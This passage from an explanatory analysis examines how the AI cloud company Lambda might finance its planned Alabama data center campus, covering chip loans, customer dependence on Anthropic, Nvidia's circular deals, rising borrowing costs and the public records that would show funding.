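But Lambda would lose money if the contract lasted only three years and the price of computing had halved by the time the customer left. Lambda could then rent out the chips for only $175 million a year, and after running costs and the loan payment it would lose $120 million in each of the last two years. Those losses would use up the earlier profits and require another $75 million from Lambda, bringing its total investment to $275 million. At the end it would own chips worth at most $100 million.

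Lambda could instead stop repaying the loan when the customer leaves. The lenders would then take the chips, but if rents had halved, the chips would probably sell for less than $400 million. If they sold for $200 million, the lenders would lose about $153 million. Lenders therefore usually want the customer's contract to last at least as long as the loan.

A customer contract can outlast the chip loan but still end long before the buildings are paid off. After five years, a borrower still owes about 77% of a 15-year loan at 7%. If the Alabama buildings and their power systems cost $9 billion, as assumed earlier, and Lambda borrowed all of it, the company would still owe about $6.9 billion when the first customers' five-year contracts ended. It would also need to borrow again for new chips.

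That second round of borrowing is the most uncertain part of paying for the campus. Lambda might open the campus in 2028 with a strong customer and a sound loan, and still struggle in 2033 if demand weakens. It could then leave some buildings empty, which would hurt the county as well as the lenders.

### Paying for one building at a time

Lambda doesn't need all $33.1 billion at the start. If lenders covered 80% of the cost, as in the example, Lambda's share of the whole campus would be $6.6 billion. Each of the four planned buildings, with its equipment, would cost roughly a quarter of the total, or about $8.3 billion, and Lambda would provide $1.7 billion of that. The $4 billion round would cover Lambda's share of two buildings if the company spent the money on nothing else.

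Starting construction would therefore show only that Lambda had found money for the early work. The later buildings would depend on new customers and probably on the planned stock market listing. Nscale, a rival, is seeking up to $3 billion from its own US listing, 金融界 reported. If Lambda's listing also raised $3 billion, that and the new funding round would total $7 billion, just over Lambda's 20% share of the full campus's cost.

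Early funding is the hardest to raise because lenders are reluctant to lend before a project has a customer, a power contract and a settled design. Lambda would therefore probably have to use its own funds for land, engineering and the first payments for grid equipment. If it then failed to find a customer, it could lose most of that money.

A campus in Washtenaw County, Michigan, is close in size to Lambda's in Alabama, with four buildings and 974 megawatts. KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency, rated $14 billion of debt to build it. Oracle had already leased the entire campus, and its parent company had guaranteed the rent. This is encouraging for Lambda because it shows that lenders will finance a site this large. But the debt is for construction, so the buildings in Alabama could well cost more than the $9 billion in the example. Lambda also has not shown that it has a tenant like Oracle.

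### Lambda's customers

No customer has publicly committed to the Alabama campus. Lambda may have one that it hasn't named, as it did when it announced its Kansas City site. But its other contracts suggest that most of the Alabama capacity is still unsold.

Lambda's order book, the total that customers have agreed to pay over the coming years, rose from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September, 东方财富网 reported. The entire $35 billion increase comes from Anthropic's contract for the site in Nueces County, Texas. The other $15 billion includes Microsoft's contract, which SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Lambda raises $1.5B+ to build data centers* (2025) described as worth several billion dollars, for tens of thousands of GPUs. The $15 billion presumably also includes the remainder of Lambda's contracts with Nvidia.

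Even if all $15 billion of the other orders were for Alabama, which is very unlikely, they would equal only about 15% of the $100 billion a full gigawatt would bring in at the Texas contract's price. Lambda could have signed a large contract since September, but it would have had good reason to announce one while it was trying to sell shares.

Demand for computing is strong enough that Lambda could plausibly find customers before 2028. Besides its deal with Lambda, Anthropic has agreed to spend $45 billion over six years with Nscale and more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026). But these contracts also show that the industry depends on a few buyers. Anthropic accounts for 70% of Lambda's order book, and if Anthropic's growth slowed, Lambda would have trouble with the Texas site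 while trying to finance Alabama.

### Who would own the buildings and the chips

Lambda says it will build the campus, but it hasn't said who will own the buildings or the chips. Its other deals suggest three possibilities.

Lambda could own everything through separate companies, each with its own loan. It used this method in August, when one of the borrowers was Lambda Compute II. Lenders like this arrangement because trouble elsewhere in Lambda's business is less likely to affect their collateral. The arrangement also limits what lenders can claim from the rest of Lambda if one project fails, so Lambda could give up that building more easily.

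Another company could own the buildings and rent them to Lambda or directly to Lambda's customer. The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease* describes such a deal for a Texas data center, very probably the one Anthropic will use. The tenant pays the taxes, insurance and running costs on top of the rent. Lambda would need far less money under such a lease, but it would owe the rent for 15 years even if its customers left after five.

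Finally, Nvidia or a customer could own the chips. In Texas, Nvidia will hold the lease and Lambda will install chips that Nvidia has bought, according to Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Signs USD 35 Bn Computing Deal with Nvidia* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Turner's *Anthropic Strikes $35bn Lambda Compute Deal* also names Nvidia as the leaseholder. The Next Web names Lambda instead, but the other two accounts are probably right because they attribute the detail directly to the Journal. If so, Lambda won its largest contract without having to pay for the building or the chips, so the contract is little evidence of whether it could finance its own campus.

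Lambda will probably combine these methods in Alabama, with different owners for the buildings and for each batch of chips. For the county, the main difference is that a lender can remove the chips. *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya considers GPUs unusually easy to finance, partly because they can move from one operator to another. That reassures lenders, but if they took the chips to another state, Lowndes County would lose much of the property it expects to tax.

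### Nvidia's several roles

Nvidia supplies all of Lambda's chips and is a shareholder, having joined a $480 million investment round in February 2025. It became Lambda's largest customer in September 2025, when it agreed to rent back about $1.5 billion of computing on its own chips, according to The Next Web's *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips*.

The larger of the two rental contracts was reportedly for 10,000 servers over four years, at $1.3 billion. That is about $3.70 per server per hour, a normal price for a single GPU but far too low for a server with eight. The contract was therefore probably for 10,000 GPUs.

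Bloomberg's source said the $917 million loan would also pay for chips under a contract with Nvidia. If that is correct, Nvidia is the unnamed customer with the investment-grade rating. Lambda would then be borrowing to buy chips from Nvidia and using Nvidia's rent to repay the loan.

Nvidia took its minority stake in Cloverleaf on August 21, 2026. The companies did not disclose the price, but The Wall Street Journal had expected several hundred million dollars, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia invests in data center developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure* (2026). Cloverleaf was the third land and power company Nvidia had bought into in quick succession. The Next Web's *Nvidia has bought into a third land and power company this month* attributes the purchases to Nvidia's next chips, which need liquid cooling and much more power per rack than older buildings can provide, so Nvidia cannot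 sell them unless someone prepares suitable sites.

The partnership also gives Cloverleaf's customers access to Nvidia's help with chips, networking, software and building design, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cloverleaf Infrastructure on Strategic Partnership with NVIDIA* (2026). Less than three months after the investment, Lambda announced it would take over the Alabama site. Nvidia may have helped bring Lambda and Cloverleaf together, though neither has said so.

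Nvidia could help far more by guaranteeing Lambda's payments, which would let lenders rely on Nvidia's finances instead of Lambda's. It has done this in Ohio, where NVIDIA (2026) announced credit support for the land, power and building shells of a campus that OpenAI will use. Nothing similar has been reported for Alabama, nor has any contract for Nvidia to rent computing there.

### Whether the circular deals are a problem

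Critics argue that these deals make demand for chips look larger than it is. If Nvidia invests $100 million in a company that spends the money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia records $100 million of sales that it funded. If Nvidia then rents the chips back, the buyer's revenue depends on Nvidia too. Dina wrote that almost every company receiving Nvidia's investments spends a large share of the money on its hardware.

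The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that such arrangements are "typically poorly disclosed" and that companies might pledge the same asset to several lenders, The Next Web reported. The bank said a collapse in AI investment could disrupt credit markets on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis.

Nvidia replies in *NVIDIA AI Factory Compute Is Becoming an Investable Asset Class* that many AI companies have customers but can't borrow enough, or cheaply enough, to serve them. In August it announced partnerships with six financial firms that aim to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. Nvidia says those firms will judge each project for themselves. Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, said the partnerships eased his concerns about circular financing because most of the money would come from outside Nvidia.

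Nvidia may still cover some of the risk that chips lose value faster than expected, up to 25% of a project. In the example above, where the lenders lost $153 million after the customer left, a guarantee of up to $250 million would have covered the whole loss. Ben Thompson, who writes about technology strategy, called such support "in a certain sense, a price cut". He worries more that the new money comes from insurers and pension funds, which are looking for safety.

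The best evidence for Nvidia's side is the rising price of renting older chips. According to Nvidia, the hourly price of a one-year rental of an H100, a GPU introduced in 2022, rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Nvidia chose these figures, but old computer equipment rarely becomes more expensive unless there is a shortage.

For Lambda, inflated demand is a smaller concern than dependence on Nvidia. Nvidia's rental contracts were worth only about 3% of the $50 billion order book, and Anthropic, which wants the computing for its own models, accounts for most of the rest. But Lambda seems to rely on Nvidia's lease and chips to deliver that computing. If Nvidia became less willing to support smaller cloud companies, the Alabama data center would be much harder to finance even if demand stayed strong. Nvidia could reduce its support for legal as well as financial reasons.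 In August, it paused a revenue-sharing program for cloud companies after internal concerns about antitrust law.

### Borrowing in late 2026

Lambda announced the campus just as borrowing was becoming more expensive for companies like it. In June, the developer Applied Digital sold bonds at 7% for a data center that CoreWeave will use, down from 10% the previous November, according to Stan (2026) in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*. By September, investors wanted 9.25% for a similar project in Virginia, according to 赵 in *AI算力融资正被重新定价*. CoreWeave had leased the whole site for 15 years, but the rating agency S&P still considered the only tenant's weak credit rating a key risk.

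CoreWeave's own bonds fell much further. By mid-October they had reached distressed levels, according to Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). They yielded about 15%, compared with an average of 8.41% for companies with weak credit ratings (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise*, 2026). By November 6, one of them yielded more than 16% (Owen, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*, 2026). CoreWeave had $104 billion in orders, twice as much as Lambda, so a large order book is not enough to satisfy lenders.

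In the example, the interest rate makes a large difference to what Lambda would keep:

| Interest rate | Yearly payment on the $800 million loan | Left for Lambda each year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $195 million | $55 million |
| 9.25% | $207 million | $43 million |
| 16% | $244 million | $6 million |

Lambda would probably not have to pay 16% for a chip loan. That is the yield on a CoreWeave bond, whose repayment depends on the whole company, while repayment of a chip loan can depend on a stronger customer. Nebius borrowed at about 6.8% in July with such a customer, and Lambda's August loan cost only slightly more. But both loans were made before CoreWeave's bonds fell, and lenders may now charge higher rates. Nscale's borrowing terms don't appear to be public.

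The sharp fall in AI shares in early November could also make it harder for Lambda to raise equity. Investors negotiated the $14.5 billion valuation before the fall and may now want a lower one. Lambda could also delay its listing if the market stays weak.

Owen wrote that CNBC linked the rise in CoreWeave's borrowing costs partly to new political obstacles to data centers. The lawsuits and the new commission majority in Lowndes County are such obstacles, and lenders may want a higher interest rate for the risk.

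Lambda could very likely finance a first building if it signed a customer with a strong credit rating, even at somewhat higher interest rates. Without such a customer, it probably couldn't borrow enough for even a quarter of the campus. To finance the full $33.1 billion, it would need several such customers, and lenders would have to remain willing to lend for years.

### How to check whether the money has arrived

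Lambda's application to list its shares would be the most useful document, because a company going public in the United States has to publish audited accounts, describe its debts and disclose its dependence on large customers. The filing should show how much of the Alabama campus Lambda has committed to pay for and whether it has sold any of the capacity.

A lender for the buildings would normally record a mortgage in the county probate office, where anyone can look it up. Lenders also file public notices of their claims on equipment, usually in the state where the borrower is registered, often Delaware for a company like Lambda. If Lambda sells rated bonds for the campus, the rating agency's announcement may describe the tenant and the length of the lease, as KBRA's did in Michigan.

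A named customer with a strong credit rating would be better news for the project than another round of investment in Lambda, because Lambda can spend that money anywhere. If Lambda has announced no customer, lender or partner for Alabama by the end of 2027, it is probably paying for any work on the site from its own limited funds.
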